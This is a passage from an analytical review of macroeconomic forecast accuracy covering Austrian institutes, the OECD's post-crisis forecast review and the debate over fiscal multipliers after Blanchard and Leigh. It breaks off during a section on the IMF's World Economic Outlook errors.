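Austria's exports and imports together equalled 104 percent of its GDP in 2017, compared with 27 percent in the United States. A forecast for Austria therefore depends heavily on what the forecaster assumes about other countries. To measure this dependence, Fortin and colleagues regress the error in the Austrian growth forecast on the errors in three assumptions: growth in the European Union and changes in the oil price and the euro–dollar exchange rate.

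$$e_t^{\text{Austria}} = c + b_1 e_t^{\text{EU}} + b_2 e_t^{\text{oil}} + b_3 e_t^{\text{euro/dollar}} + u_t$$

Of the three assumptions, EU growth matters most. In the year-ahead forecasts, an institute that overpredicted EU growth by one percentage point typically overpredicted Austrian growth by 0.8 to 1.0 points. Errors in the three assumptions account for about 90 percent of the variation in the Austrian growth errors for forecasts made in the March before the forecast year. That share falls to 50 percent for the IHS and 55 percent for WIFO by March of the forecast year, and to about a quarter by December. The two institutes' results are very similar, and leaving out 2009 changes little.

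WIFO's earliest forecasts had an RMSE of 1.61 percentage points. If the three assumptions explain 90 percent of the variation in the errors, the unexplained part has a typical size of about 0.5 points, compared with an RMSE of 0.81 for the forecasts WIFO made a year later. Knowing EU growth in advance would apparently have reduced the errors more than twelve months of additional Austrian data did. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of the assumptions, because the regression's coefficients were fitted to the same 22 years.

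The exchange rate has no detectable effect, and the oil price matters only for the IHS's two earliest forecasts. In those, the IHS was too optimistic about growth when it expected too high an oil price, even though expensive oil should hurt Austria. The paper's explanation is that an overpredicted oil price often goes with an overpredicted world economy, because strong demand pushes up both.

Errors in the inflation forecasts were linked to errors in the assumed oil price, but not to errors in assumed EU growth. In the year-ahead forecasts, overpredicting the rise in the oil price by ten percentage points was associated with overpredicting Austrian inflation by 0.2 to 0.3 points. In the three earliest rounds, errors in the assumptions account for half to two-thirds of the variation in the inflation errors.

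Fortin and colleagues recommend that forecasters in small open economies focus on getting their external assumptions right. But assumptions about EU growth are themselves forecasts, exposed to the same shocks. When a financial crisis hits the whole continent, an Austrian institute will be wrong about Germany, Italy and Austria at the same time. The regression shows that these errors move together, but not that better assumptions were available.

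Fortin and colleagues cite an analysis by Fenz and colleagues at the OeNB that reaches a similar result by a different method. It attributes 91 percent of the variance of year-ahead errors for Austrian growth to global and euro-area shocks, and 9 percent to shocks within Austria. For current-year forecasts, the Austrian share rises to 42 percent. Fortin and colleagues suspect that data revisions matter more for these forecasts, but leave measuring their contribution to later research.

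## The OECD's review of its own forecasts for 2007–12

The Austrian studies trace most of the error in year-ahead forecasts to events abroad. The OECD forecasts growth for Austria and most of Austria's trading partners, so if it fails to predict a slump in Germany, that is also its own forecast error. In *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* (Pain, Lewis and colleagues, 2014), five OECD economists compared its growth and inflation projections for 2007–12 with the outcomes. Lewis and Pain published the findings in the OECD's journal the same year, in *Lessons from OECD forecasts during and after the financial crisis*. They concluded that the OECD had repeatedly overestimated growth, first by missing the depth of the slump and then by expecting too strong a recovery.

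### What the OECD knew before the crisis

OECD economists had evaluated the organisation's forecasts before. Koutsogeorgopoulou (2000), in *A post mortem on Economic Outlook projections*, reviewed the projections for the G7 up to 1998. Vogel (2007), in *How do the OECD Growth Projections for the G7 Economies Perform?*, did the same for 1991–2006, which gave the OECD an assessment of its accuracy just before the crisis.

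Vogel found the OECD's projections for the current year unbiased and efficient. According to Turner, who summarises Vogel's study, they predicted about three-quarters of the turning points in growth. The projections for the following year were poor. They overpredicted growth on average, mainly because they missed slowdowns, and those published in May predicted only 6 percent of turning points. A naive forecast was on average a better guide to the following year than the May projection, though the November projection did add some information to a naive forecast.

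The OECD therefore knew in 2007 that its year-ahead projections tended to miss downturns. But Vogel's sample contained no slump on the scale of 2009, so it gave little indication of how large the errors could be in one.

The OECD's models were also poorly equipped for a banking crisis. Turner lists the global models it has used since the 1980s.

| Model | In use from | Countries or regions | Variables for a large country | Includes wealth | Forward-looking |
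|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERLINK | early 1980s | 30 | 250 | no | no |
| Small Global Model | 2001 | 4 | under 20 | no | yes |
| OECD Global Model | 2006 | 9 | 300 | yes | no |
| NiGEM | 2010 | 50 | 500 | yes | yes |

The models did not include wealth, through which falling asset prices reduce spending, until the 2006 model. Large models of this kind include policy interest rates and exchange rates, but Turner notes that they capture other financial conditions badly or not at all, such as how willing banks are to lend and how much more companies pay to borrow than governments do. In a model without these variables, the first visible effect of a banking crisis may be the central bank's interest rate cut, which raises the growth forecast. The country desks' judgment decides the published figure, so they could have overruled such a result, but the models gave them no reason to.

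### How large the errors were

Pain and colleagues examine three projections for each year, published in May of that year and in November and May of the year before. Their horizons are about 7, 13 and 19 months. The average errors for OECD countries, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Years forecast | May, year before | November, year before | May, same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–12 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
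| 2007–09 | −2.6 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| 2010–12 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Turner's summary of the review gives slightly larger overpredictions for the two May projections in 2007–12, of 1.5 and 0.15 points.

Most of the overprediction at the longest horizon comes from 2009. Turner reports that the May 2008 projections overestimated growth in that year by more than 5 points in the average OECD country. The average error of −1.4 points over six years adds up to −8.4, so 2009 accounts for about 60 percent of the total. The other five years would average no worse than about −0.7. The November projections for 2009 came two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, yet the average error of the November projections for 2007–09 is still −1.8.

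The average errors for 2010–12 look small, which seems to conflict with the conclusion that the OECD also expected too strong a recovery. Most likely, errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Economies rebounded in 2010 faster than forecasters had expected at the worst point of the slump, and growth then fell short of forecasts in much of Europe as the debt crisis spread.

Inflation was higher than projected on average over the same period. Weak demand alone would have lowered both growth and inflation, so something else must have contributed. Higher energy prices may be one cause. Another may be that the OECD overestimated potential output, the level of GDP an economy can sustain without inflation rising. Turner reports that it did so for all the major economies just before the crisis. Such a mistake can directly raise the growth forecast, because the desks usually assume that GDP converges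 towards potential over the forecast period. If the estimate of potential is 2 percent too high and a desk assumes the gap closes over two years, the error adds about a percentage point to projected growth in each year.

### Biased, but informative

Formal tests reject the hypothesis that the projections were unbiased, both for the current year and for the next. The average overprediction for the current year was 0.1 percentage points, which is smaller than a normal data revision, but for the next year it was 1.4 points, most of an ordinary year's growth in a rich economy.

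The large number of countries can make such tests look more conclusive than they are. More than thirty countries over six years yield about 200 errors, but the same shock hit them all in 2009. A test that treats these errors as independent may indicate a systematic bias when forecasters had one very bad year. The case for a lasting bias in the year-ahead projections is stronger because Vogel had found a bias in the same direction before the crisis.

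Pain and colleagues also find that the projections contained useful information and, at some horizons, were more accurate than a forecast that repeats last year's growth rate. Most of this success was in the current-year projections. Turner describes the year-ahead projections as often little better than naive forecasts.

The encompassing test suggests that the current-year projections used nearly all the information in last year's growth rate. Turner reports a coefficient of 0.95 on the projection and −0.07 on last year's growth, with an insignificant intercept. The second coefficient is statistically significant, so the projections formally fail the test. However, even a difference of five percentage points in last year's growth would change the predicted outcome by only 0.35 percentage points.

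Much of the success of the current-year forecasts comes from the way annual growth is calculated. First-quarter GDP is sometimes available by late May, and growth in that quarter and last year's quarters together carries ten-sixteenths of the weight in annual growth. Nowcasting models help predict the second and third quarters, which carry another five-sixteenths. Only the remaining sixteenth depends on the fourth quarter, so a forecaster can predict the year's growth well without knowing what will happen after September.

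The projections also failed the efficiency tests, but this result is difficult to interpret because the sample is so short. Almost anything that was unusually high in 2007 and 2008, such as house or oil prices, would appear to predict the errors for 2009.

In the review's sample, growth rose from one year to the next in 56 cases and fell in 118. The OECD predicted about 90 percent of the rises, but its May projections for the following year were no better than a coin toss at predicting the falls. If the 90 percent also applies to those May projections and "no better than a coin toss" means exactly half, the cases divide roughly as follows.

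| | Growth rose | Growth fell |
|---|---|---|
| OECD projected a rise | 50 | 59 |
| OECD projected a fall | 6 | 59 |

The OECD's projections of slower growth were right about nine times in ten, but its projections of faster growth were right less than half the time. Overall, 63 percent of the projections were correct. Predicting slower growth every time would have been right in 68 percent of cases, but only by luck, because the period included two crises.

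The same weakness appears over a longer period. Turner reports that for the G7 over 1971–2012, current-year projections got the direction right in 80 to 90 percent of cases, while year-ahead projections predicted fewer than half of the falls in growth.

### Why some countries had larger errors

Pain and colleagues find that the OECD's errors in the crisis years were larger for countries that were more open to trade and had a greater presence of foreign banks. The OECD also overpredicted growth more in countries that had stricter regulation before the crisis or thinly capitalised banks. In the recovery, growth fell short of the forecasts in European countries where bond spreads, the extra interest that governments paid, were higher than the OECD had assumed. Budget cuts explained little of the shortfall.

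Each of the links found for the crisis years has a plausible explanation. World trade collapsed in 2009, which hurt exporters most. Foreign banks could respond to losses at home by lending less abroad. Strict regulation can slow the movement of workers and capital out of shrinking industries. Banks with little capital have to cut lending soon after they start to make losses.

It is tempting to conclude that the OECD should have seen the larger errors coming, since anyone could look up a country's trade share in 2007. This does not follow. Suppose that the error for country *i* in year *t* is

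$$e_{i,t} = x_i s_t + u_{i,t}$$

where $x_i$ is the country's exposure to the world economy, $s_t$ is the surprise in world growth that year and $u_{i,t}$ is everything else. Take one country with an exposure of 1.5 and another with 0.5, and ignore the last term. If world growth is 4 points weaker than expected, their errors are −6 and −2. If it is 2 points stronger, they are +3 and +1. In both years exposure fully explains why one country's error is larger than the other's. Yet nobody could have used it to improve either forecast without knowing whether the surprise would be good or bad. A desk that routinely lowered its forecasts for open economies would have done better in 2009 and worse in every year of unexpectedly strong world growth.

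To show that the errors were avoidable, the review would need evidence that the same traits had predicted errors in earlier years, or that forecasters could have anticipated the world slump. Many small European economies are both very open and dependent on foreign banks, so the effects of these two traits are also hard to separate with only thirty-odd countries.

Thin bank capital is a partial exception. It makes a bad year worse without improving a good year by as much, so it helps forecasters judge risk even when they don't know whether growth will beat or miss their forecast. A forecaster who noticed it in 2007 would have had little reason to lower the central projection by much, but good reason to warn that growth could fall far below it.

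### The comparison with the 1970s

According to the review, the OECD had made errors of similar size during the first oil price shock of the 1970s. Turner gives the review's figures for the average G7 country. Each ratio is the root mean square error (RMSE) divided by the standard deviation of growth.

| Years forecast | May, same year: RMSE | May, same year: ratio | May, year before: RMSE | May, year before: ratio |
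|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–81 | 1.3 | 0.5 | not available | not available |
| 1982–90 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1991–2006 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2007–12 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The May projections for the following year begin only in 1982, so they cannot be compared with projections from the oil shock. Projections for the current year were clearly less accurate in the 1970s than in 2007–12, with an RMSE nearly twice as large.

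The root mean squared error (RMSE) of the year-ahead projections rose from 1.6 before the crisis to 2.7 during it because growth became more volatile. Relative to that volatility, the projections were no worse than before. The ratio of the RMSE to the standard deviation of growth was above one in both periods, so each period's average growth, had it been known in advance, would have been a more accurate forecast.

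The current-year ratio of 0.3 somewhat overstates the forecasts' accuracy. By May 2009 output had already collapsed, so forecasters could see much of what made that year's growth so unusual. The collapse also greatly increased the standard deviation in the ratio's denominator.

The precedent is only a limited defence. Turner cites the economist Lawrence Klein, who wrote in 1982 that models had not properly integrated "food, fuel and flexible exchange rates". After 2008, the missing parts were banks and credit. Both times, modellers added what had caused the last crisis, which helps with the next one only if it has a similar cause. Two failures of this size in about 35 years also suggest that users of year-ahead projections should expect another.

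### Projections and forecasts

The OECD also defends its figures as conditional projections, as Lombardelli describes them in *Lessons from recent OECD experience of macroeconomic forecasting*, rather than ordinary forecasts. They give the most likely outcome if its published assumptions about policy, exchange rates and commodity prices hold. An error can therefore mean that an assumption failed even though the economic reasoning was sound.

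The words "most likely" matter as much as the conditions. Suppose that growth next year will be 2.5 percent with a probability of 90 percent, and −3.5 percent with a probability of 10 percent. The most likely outcome is 2.5 percent, but the average outcome is lower:

$$0.9 \times 2.5 + 0.1 \times (-3.5) = 1.9$$

A forecaster who knows these odds exactly and always publishes the most likely figure will overpredict growth by 0.6 points on average and never predict a slump. So a forecaster can understand the economy perfectly and still show some bias and miss many downturns. But a finance ministry that bases its budgets on the most likely figure will, on average, collect less revenue than it planned, so it needs the average expected growth rate of 1.9%, or at least the odds.

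Lombardelli adds that a projection can turn out wrong because governments acted on it. If it warns of weak growth and they respond by spending more, growth may be stronger than projected. This can happen, but the resulting errors have the opposite sign to those of 2007–12, when growth was weaker than projected.

The argument that forecasts depend on their assumptions is more relevant to the recovery years. The OECD repeatedly assumed that the euro area crisis would stabilise or ease, and Lewis and Pain find that this played an important role in its forecast errors during the recovery. A single failure of such an assumption may be bad luck, but choosing one that repeatedly fails in the same direction is itself a forecasting mistake, even if every edition states it openly. In 2012 the OECD did publish a stylised downside scenario for the euro area, which gave readers at least one alternative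 to the central projection.

Measuring how much of an error comes from the assumptions means recalculating the projection with the values that actually occurred. Turner notes that when a single model generates a forecast, errors in the model, the assumptions and the forecaster's judgment can be separated. The OECD's process relies on country desks that may ignore their equations, so nobody can simply rerun it. It is therefore difficult to verify, for any particular error, that the reasoning was sound and only the assumptions failed.

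### What the OECD changed

The review led to several changes in procedure. Country desks now receive more specific guidance at the meeting that opens each forecasting round, and that guidance carries more weight. Turner attributes this change to the view that spillovers between countries had contributed to similar errors in many of them. By 2016 the OECD arguably directed its desks more firmly than most other international organisations. Central guidance should prevent the Austrian desk from assuming healthy German demand while the German desk forecasts a recession. But if the central view is wrong, it will make the forecast errors for different countries more alike.

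The OECD built financial conditions indices for the major economies to fill the gap in its models. The indices combine interest rates, exchange rates, surveys of bank lending, and the spread between corporate and government borrowing costs. Economists use changes in the index since the last forecasting round to help decide how far to revise the growth projection.

The OECD also gave more weight to its nowcasting models, which had performed fairly well in the crisis. They were slow to pick up the strength of the contraction in the third quarter of 2008, but then showed both the downturn and the rebound relatively quickly. According to Turner, the OECD's separate leading indicators signalled the recession early, though by design they cannot measure a recession's depth.

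An obvious next step was to give these models much more data, including share prices, credit and house prices. In *Forecasting GDP during and after the Great Recession*, Ollivaud, Pionnier and Schwellnus describe a 2016 test of this idea, in which they and two colleagues compared the OECD's traditional models, which use five or six indicators, with state-of-the-art models that use up to 150. The two kinds forecast quarterly GDP about equally well. Both made large errors during the recession, even around the date when the official GDP figure was published. Ollivaud and colleagues explain that many indicators duplicate one another and each adds noise. Which indicators matter is obvious afterwards but very hard to identify at the time. If so, a lack of data on financial markets was not the main reason the short-term models fell short, and better versions would have done little to improve a projection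 made in May 2008 for the whole of 2009.

The OECD has also changed how it presents uncertainty. It comments more on the risks around its central projection and uses its global model to simulate alternatives, such as a financial shock from Brexit or weaker demand in China. Its economists have also worked on fan charts, which show a widening range of possible outcomes around the central projection. In *Designing fan charts for GDP growth forecasts to better reflect downturn risks*, Turner proposes two versions of the chart, one for safe periods and one for periods when housing or credit indicators point to a possible downturn. In *Fan charts around GDP projections based on probit models of downturn risk*, Turner, Chalaux and Morgavi (2018) base the chart's width on past forecast errors and its tilt on the estimated probability of a downturn. The warning signs two to four quarters ahead include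 an inverted yield curve (long-term interest rates below short-term ones) and sharp falls in house prices, share prices or credit.

This approach suits the evidence better than trying again to improve the central figure. In the example with a 10 percent risk of a slump, the chart would keep 2.5 percent as the most likely outcome and show the slump as well. Evaluators could also check whether outcomes fall outside the published range as often as they should.

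### The record since 2012

Later OECD studies cover the following years less thoroughly. Lombardelli plots average absolute errors for the G7 over fifty years, up to 2022. Outside years of major shocks, the errors after the financial crisis were generally about as large as in earlier decades. They were particularly large in the pandemic. This gives little support to the idea that the reforms made ordinary forecasts more accurate. Turner had seen current-year projections improve over time, but that evidence ended in 2012 and left out the errors for 2008.

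The pandemic also reversed the sign of the errors. Koelle, Kwak and Brunnengräber (2026), in *Macroeconomic policies and OECD policy advice during the COVID-19 pandemic*, examine the four editions of the *Economic Outlook* from June 2020 to December 2021 and find that all of them underestimated the recovery. In June 2020 the OECD published two scenarios instead of one central projection, with and without a second wave of infections before the end of the year. It compared the situation with the financial crisis and the Great Depression, both of which had left output low for years. In December 2020 it projected that GDP in the average OECD country would return to its pre-pandemic level in late 2022, almost three years after the pandemic began. The recovery actually took five quarters, compared with a little over three years after 2008.

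The OECD expected too fast a recovery after 2008 and too slow a recovery after 2020. Lowering every projection to correct the earlier bias would have made the later errors worse.

Part of the underestimate came from errors in the data. The accounts available in May 2021 showed first-quarter GDP in the average country 3 percent below its pre-pandemic level, but later figures showed a gap of less than 1 percent. Annualised growth in that quarter was about 5 percent, almost twice the rate in the official releases. For Slovenia, the estimate rose from 6 to 18.1 percent. Koelle and colleagues note that these errors did not become fully apparent until more than two years later. The OECD usually compares its forecasts with the figures in the following May's *Economic Outlook*, so this comparison misses some of the underprediction.

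The desks could also no longer use unemployment to check the GDP figures. Before the pandemic, unemployment tended to be high when output was below potential, but Koelle and colleagues find almost no correlation between the two during the pandemic. One likely reason is that governments were paying firms to keep their workers. To follow the economy more closely, the OECD built a weekly tracker that estimates GDP from Google searches.

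After the next shock, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the OECD at first published no detailed projections. Its interim report of March 2022 contained simulations of how the war might affect growth and inflation instead of figures for individual countries. Lombardelli presents this as a flexible response to extreme uncertainty, and the simulations may well have been more useful to governments than a single number. But evaluators have no regular OECD forecast from that round, and an error series that skips such rounds will make the OECD look more accurate in crises than it was.

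## Did forecasters underestimate the cost of budget cuts?

From 2010 many European governments cut spending and raised taxes to reduce the deficits left by the financial crisis. Growth was then weaker than expected in several of these countries. In October 2012 the IMF suggested in its *World Economic Outlook* that forecasters, including its own, had underestimated how much these measures would reduce growth. *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (Blanchard and Leigh, 2013) set out the evidence in full three months later. Blanchard was the IMF's chief economist, and the IMF was lending to Greece, Ireland and Portugal on condition that they reduce their deficits. The OECD's economists later examined the same question and reached a different conclusion.

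### The fiscal multiplier

The fiscal multiplier measures how much a change in the government's budget affects output. If a government tightens its budget by 1 percent of GDP and GDP ends up 0.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, the multiplier is 0.5. With the same multiplier, a stimulus of 1 percent of GDP would raise GDP by 0.5 percent.

The multiplier varies with economic conditions. A central bank can normally soften the effect of budget cuts by lowering interest rates, but in 2010 rates in much of Europe were already close to zero. Households and companies that could not borrow also had to spend less as soon as their incomes fell. Blanchard and Leigh cite estimates for the United States by Alan Auerbach and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, which range from near zero in normal times to about 2.5 in recessions.

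Forecasters rarely state the multiplier implicit in their models and judgment, so Blanchard and Leigh had to guess what the IMF's country teams had assumed. They settled on about 0.5, the average in several studies of rich economies before the crisis.

### Inferring the multiplier from forecast errors

Let *T* be the tightening a government carried out, as a percentage of GDP, and $\hat T$ the tightening that the IMF expected. Let *m* be the true multiplier and $\hat m$ the one implicit in the forecast. If *a* is the growth a country would have had without any tightening, and $\hat a$ the IMF's forecast of it, then actual growth is $a - mT$ and forecast growth is $\hat a - \hat m \hat T$. The forecast error is the difference:

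$$e = (\hat m - m)\,\hat T \;-\; m\,(T - \hat T) \;+\; (a - \hat a)$$

This derivation follows Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr (2022), in *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers*. If the IMF used the right multiplier, the first term vanishes, and the error should have nothing to do with how much tightening the IMF expected. The test is therefore a regression across countries:

$$e_i = \alpha + \beta\,\hat T_i + u_i$$

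If the forecasts are efficient and use the correct multiplier, β is zero. A negative β means that growth fell further short of the forecast where the IMF expected more tightening. β equals $\hat m - m$ only if the other two terms were unrelated to expected tightening, and most of the later dispute is about whether they were.

Blanchard and Leigh used the IMF's April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies. They calculated the forecast errors for growth over 2010 and 2011 together, to allow for delayed effects. They measured tightening by the change in the structural balance, the government's budget balance excluding the effects of the business cycle and one-off items such as bank rescues. When they regressed the errors on expected tightening, the estimated slope was −1.095, with a standard error of 0.255 (a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to −0.6). Differences in expected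 tightening accounted for half of the variation in the errors.

In an invented example, a country would grow by 5 percent over the two years without any cuts, but its government plans to tighten by 3 percent of GDP. A forecaster who assumes a multiplier of 0.5 expects the cuts to reduce growth by 1.5 points and predicts 3.5 percent. If the true multiplier is 1.6, the cuts reduce growth by 4.8 points, to 0.2 percent, and the forecast error is −3.3 points. Growth was better than forecast in countries that planned no tightening, which gives the regression an intercept of 0.775. The estimated line would therefore put this country's error at about −2.5 points.

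That intercept limits what the test can explain. The IMF expected tightening of only 0.5 percent of GDP on average across the 26 economies. At the estimated slope, this lowers growth by about 0.6 points over two years, but favourable surprises elsewhere more than offset it, and growth in the average country was 0.2 points higher than forecast. The regression shows why some countries did worse than others in 2010–11, but it does not explain a general shortfall because this sample had none.

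### Why the OECD reached a different answer

The OECD paper *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* found a link between budget cuts and errors in growth forecasts only in some years, and only when Greece was in the sample. It attributed the errors more to the OECD's mistaken assumption that the euro crisis would ease and bond spreads would narrow.

Part of the disagreement may come from the forecasts themselves. Blanchard and Leigh repeated their test with other forecasters' figures. For the 17 economies that all of them covered, the slope was −1.13 for the IMF, −0.90 for the European Commission, −0.77 for the Economist Intelligence Unit (a private firm) and −0.53 for the OECD. A table in the OECD's *Economic Outlook* of December 2010 suggested multipliers close to 1 for a mixture of spending cuts and tax increases. If the OECD's forecasters assumed a multiplier of 1 and the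 IMF's assumed 0.5, the two slopes imply almost the same true multiplier, 1.5 for the OECD and 1.6 for the IMF. The OECD would then have found less underestimation because its own forecasts had assumed a multiplier closer to the true one. However, nobody knows whether the forecasters used those figures. Even the OECD's slope is also more than four times its standard error.

The OECD had also sounded closer to the IMF at the time. Ducoudré reports in *Revising the multipliers and revising the forecasts* that when the OECD cut its 2013 growth forecast for the euro area from 0.9 to 0.1 percent, it said it shared the view that multipliers were then high.

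### Were bond spreads a cause or a consequence?

The European Commission, which was responsible for enforcing the EU's deficit rules, defended the cuts. The day after the IMF's report, a spokesperson said that the cuts had of course hurt growth but that governments needed them to regain room for later investment, according to Agence Europe's *Commission turns a deaf ear to impact of austerity* (2012). The Commission replied more fully in November in its *European Economic Forecast. Autumn 2012* (2012).

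One of the Commission's two statistical objections was that the errors for 2010–11 mostly reflected unexpectedly high growth in 2010, in countries that were still stimulating their economies. This objection is weaker than it looks, because stimulus that works better than expected also suggests that the multiplier was underestimated. Blanchard and Leigh nevertheless split their sample and found a slope of −1.06 for countries that had loosened their budgets in 2010 and tightened them in 2011, and −1.22 for the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance.

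The other, more serious objection was that the link between errors and budget policy disappeared once the Commission took account of the rise in government bond yields. On this view, growth suffered because investors lost confidence. *Knife-edge majority forebodes ill for Greek coalition* (A Viagem dos Argonautas, 2012), a press briefing from that week, summarises the Commission's argument that the Spanish and Greek governments had cut too little, which frightened investors, pushed up interest rates and choked off credit.

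Blanchard and Leigh replied that a regression should not include anything that happened after the forecast. Suppose cuts reduce growth by more than expected. Tax revenue falls, lenders doubt that the government can repay, yields rise, and growth falls further. Holding yields constant would then remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure. They ran such a regression anyway, with the price of insurance against a government default, and the slope shrank only to −0.84, with a standard error of 0.30. Economia e Politica's *Keynesian multiplier* describes a similar test with interest rates, in which the slope was −0.81 and still significant.

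The same reasoning applies to the OECD's finding about bond spreads, because weak growth can itself widen spreads. The OECD identified an assumption that failed, but its finding does not rule out that budget cuts contributed to the failure.

But markets may also have driven both the cuts and the disappointing growth. The governments under the most pressure from investors announced the largest cuts, and the crisis then deepened in the same countries for other reasons. In the equation above, $a - \hat a$ would be most negative where $\hat T$ was highest, and β would be negative even with a correct multiplier. Blanchard and Leigh therefore controlled for conditions that forecasters could already see. The slope was −0.99 when they controlled for the cost of default insurance in early 2010, −1.15 with the initial debt ratio and −0.94 with the pre-crisis current account. But the OECD's explanation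 concerns an escalation that neither investors nor forecasters had yet foreseen, which these controls cannot capture.

### How much depends on a few countries

With 26 observations, one or two countries can change the slope. Germany and Greece had the largest expected policy changes, and leaving them out reduces the slope to −0.78, with a standard error of 0.35. It remains significant at the 5 percent level, but the confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to almost zero, and expected tightening accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the errors. Leaving out the five countries with IMF loan programmes gives a slope of −0.81. The finding for the IMF's forecasts therefore holds without Greece, but the estimated effect is smaller and less precise.

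Statistical methods that reduce the influence of unusual observations give slopes between −0.9 and −1.3. These methods make more difference when Blanchard and Leigh add ten advanced economies outside Europe. Without them, the slope for all 36 economies is −0.54 and no longer significant, largely because of two countries. New Zealand's growth fell nearly 7 points below the fitted line after the 2010 earthquake, and Singapore's exceeded it by more than 10. When such cases get less weight, the slope is −0.96.

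Restricting the sample to economies with interest rates near zero gives a slope of −0.99. This is consistent with low rates being the reason for the large multipliers, but the restriction also removes the two worst outliers, New Zealand and Singapore. The comparison with 14 emerging economies doesn't settle the question either. Their slope is 0.01, but with a standard error of 0.43 it is compatible with an underestimation nearly as large as Europe's.

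### Other years and later data

Blanchard and Leigh focused on 2010 because governments had announced large cuts then and conditions favoured high multipliers. It is also the year with the steepest slope of the four. But that slope is more than four times its standard error, which would be remarkable even for the steepest of four, so the choice of year alone cannot explain it. This does not show whether the relationship held in other years.

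*Update Blanchard and Leigh estimates*, by the Dutch government's economic research bureau (CPB), re-estimated the slope with the same IMF forecasts but growth data from October 2015. Gros and colleagues re-estimated it with the Commission's spring forecasts for the EU and growth data from 2019. The table gives the slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

| Years forecast | Blanchard and Leigh | CPB | Gros and colleagues |
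|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −0.70 (0.19) | −0.67 (0.21) | −0.46 (0.25) |
| 2010–11 | −1.10 (0.26) | −1.31 (0.44) | −1.15 (0.36) |
| 2011–12 | −0.47 (0.45) | −0.48 (0.54) | 0.14 (0.11) |
| 2012–13 | −0.36 (0.15) | −0.50 (0.29) | −0.33 (0.21) |
| 2013–14 | – | 0.09 (0.28) | – |
| 2014–15 | – | 0.04 (0.93) | – |

The result for 2010–11 holds with newer data and with a different forecaster. For 2011–12, at the height of the euro crisis, the slope based on the IMF's forecasts is too imprecise to rule out either no underestimation or as much as the year before. The 2012–13 figures in the first column are preliminary, because Blanchard and Leigh had to use the IMF's latest forecasts in place of outcomes. For 1997–2008 they found a slope of −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

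The slope may have faded because multipliers fell as credit became easier to get, or because forecasters learned to assume higher ones. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures only the gap between the true and the assumed multiplier.

Gros and colleagues try to estimate the true multiplier directly. They object that Blanchard and Leigh's regression leaves out the second term of the equation, the difference between actual and expected tightening. The criticism is fair for 2009–10, because the tightening that the IMF forecast for euro area countries in April 2009 was almost unrelated to the tightening they carried out. The omission matters less for 2010–11, because Blanchard and Leigh found that an extra point of expected tightening went with 1.06 points of actual tightening, and adding the missing term to their data hardly changes the slope.

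The coefficient on the missing term should equal the true multiplier. With the Commission's forecasts for 2010–11, it is 0.77 for the EU and 0.63 for the euro area. Gros and colleagues conclude that the multiplier never exceeded one and that the data do not support the claim that austerity was unexpectedly damaging. But combined with a slope of −1.39, a true multiplier of 0.63 implies that the Commission had assumed one of −0.76, and so expected budget cuts to raise growth substantially. Some economists did argue that cuts could restore enough confidence to do that, but it is at least as likely that one of the two estimates is wrong.

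The estimate of the true multiplier is more doubtful, because governments change their plans when growth surprises them. If a government abandons cuts in a slump, weak growth coincides with less tightening than planned, which makes the estimate too small. If it instead makes further cuts to meet its deficit target, the estimate is too large. Even without this bias, the estimate of 0.77 has a standard error of 0.25, so the true multiplier could be somewhat above one.

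The sign of the slope changed after the crisis. In *Fiscal policy and growth forecasts in the EU*, Cronin and McQuinn (2021) applied the test to 26 EU countries in 2013–18, one year at a time. The slope was 0.60 with the governments' own forecasts and 0.57 with the Commission's. They conclude that forecasters had gone from underestimating the multiplier to overestimating it. However, controlling for the previous year's growth reduces the slope with the Commission's forecasts to 0.33, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

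One would also expect a change of sign if the countries planning large cuts were simply those most exposed to the euro crisis. Growth in those countries would fall short of forecasts while the crisis worsened and exceed them once it eased, whatever the multiplier. This could explain only part of Cronin and McQuinn's result, because they compare each country with its own average, which removes any lasting difference in exposure.

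The more recent *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) estimates multipliers for the six largest EU economies without using forecast errors. It finds that they are mostly below one and differ between countries and types of spending. Jovanovic's earlier paper, *Growth Forecast Errors and Government Investment and Consumption Multipliers*, used Blanchard and Leigh's method and found that policymakers in highly indebted countries had probably underestimated the effect of public investment much more than that of other government spending. A forecaster who replaced a multiplier of 0.5 with 1.6 for every budget cut would therefore be applying an average correction from 26 countries in two unusual years.

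## The IMF's World Economic Outlook: good at one year, optimistic at five

Blanchard and Leigh tested forecasts of growth over two-year periods in a few dozen economies. The WEO forecasts growth for almost all of the IMF's 190 member countries. Celasun and colleagues evaluated these forecasts for 2004–17. They found little bias in forecasts for the current and following year, but the IMF tended to overestimate growth in the years after that.

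*An Evaluation of the World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Timmermann, 2007) examined current-year and next-year forecasts for 178 countries over 1990–2003. Timmermann, an academic economist, is also one of the later study's four authors. *IMF Forecasts* (2014), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, adds surveys of the people who make and use the forecasts. The office is independent of the IMF's management.

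### Horizons and country groups

The WEO's twelve horizons run from about three months to almost six years. Celasun and colleagues also divide the results into twelve overlapping country groups: the whole world, three income groups (advanced, emerging-market and low-income economies), fuel exporters and fuel importers among the emerging and low-income economies, five regions, and a group for all the years countries spent in IMF-supported programmes. Most of the results describe the median country, so small economies count as much as large ones.

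The main results leave out 2009, so there are at most 13 years for each country at each horizon. Five-year forecasts are even harder to compare with the earlier period, because their record begins with growth in 1995 and has only nine outcomes up to 2003.

### Errors grow for two years, then level off

The table gives the RMSE of the median country in percentage points. Fuel exporters also count towards the emerging and low-income groups.

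| Group | Autumn, current year | Next year | Three to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 0.7 | 1.8 (spring) | about 1.8 |
| Emerging and low-income economies | 1.2–1.5 | just above 2 (autumn) | about 2 |
| Fuel exporters | almost 2 | – | about 3.7 |

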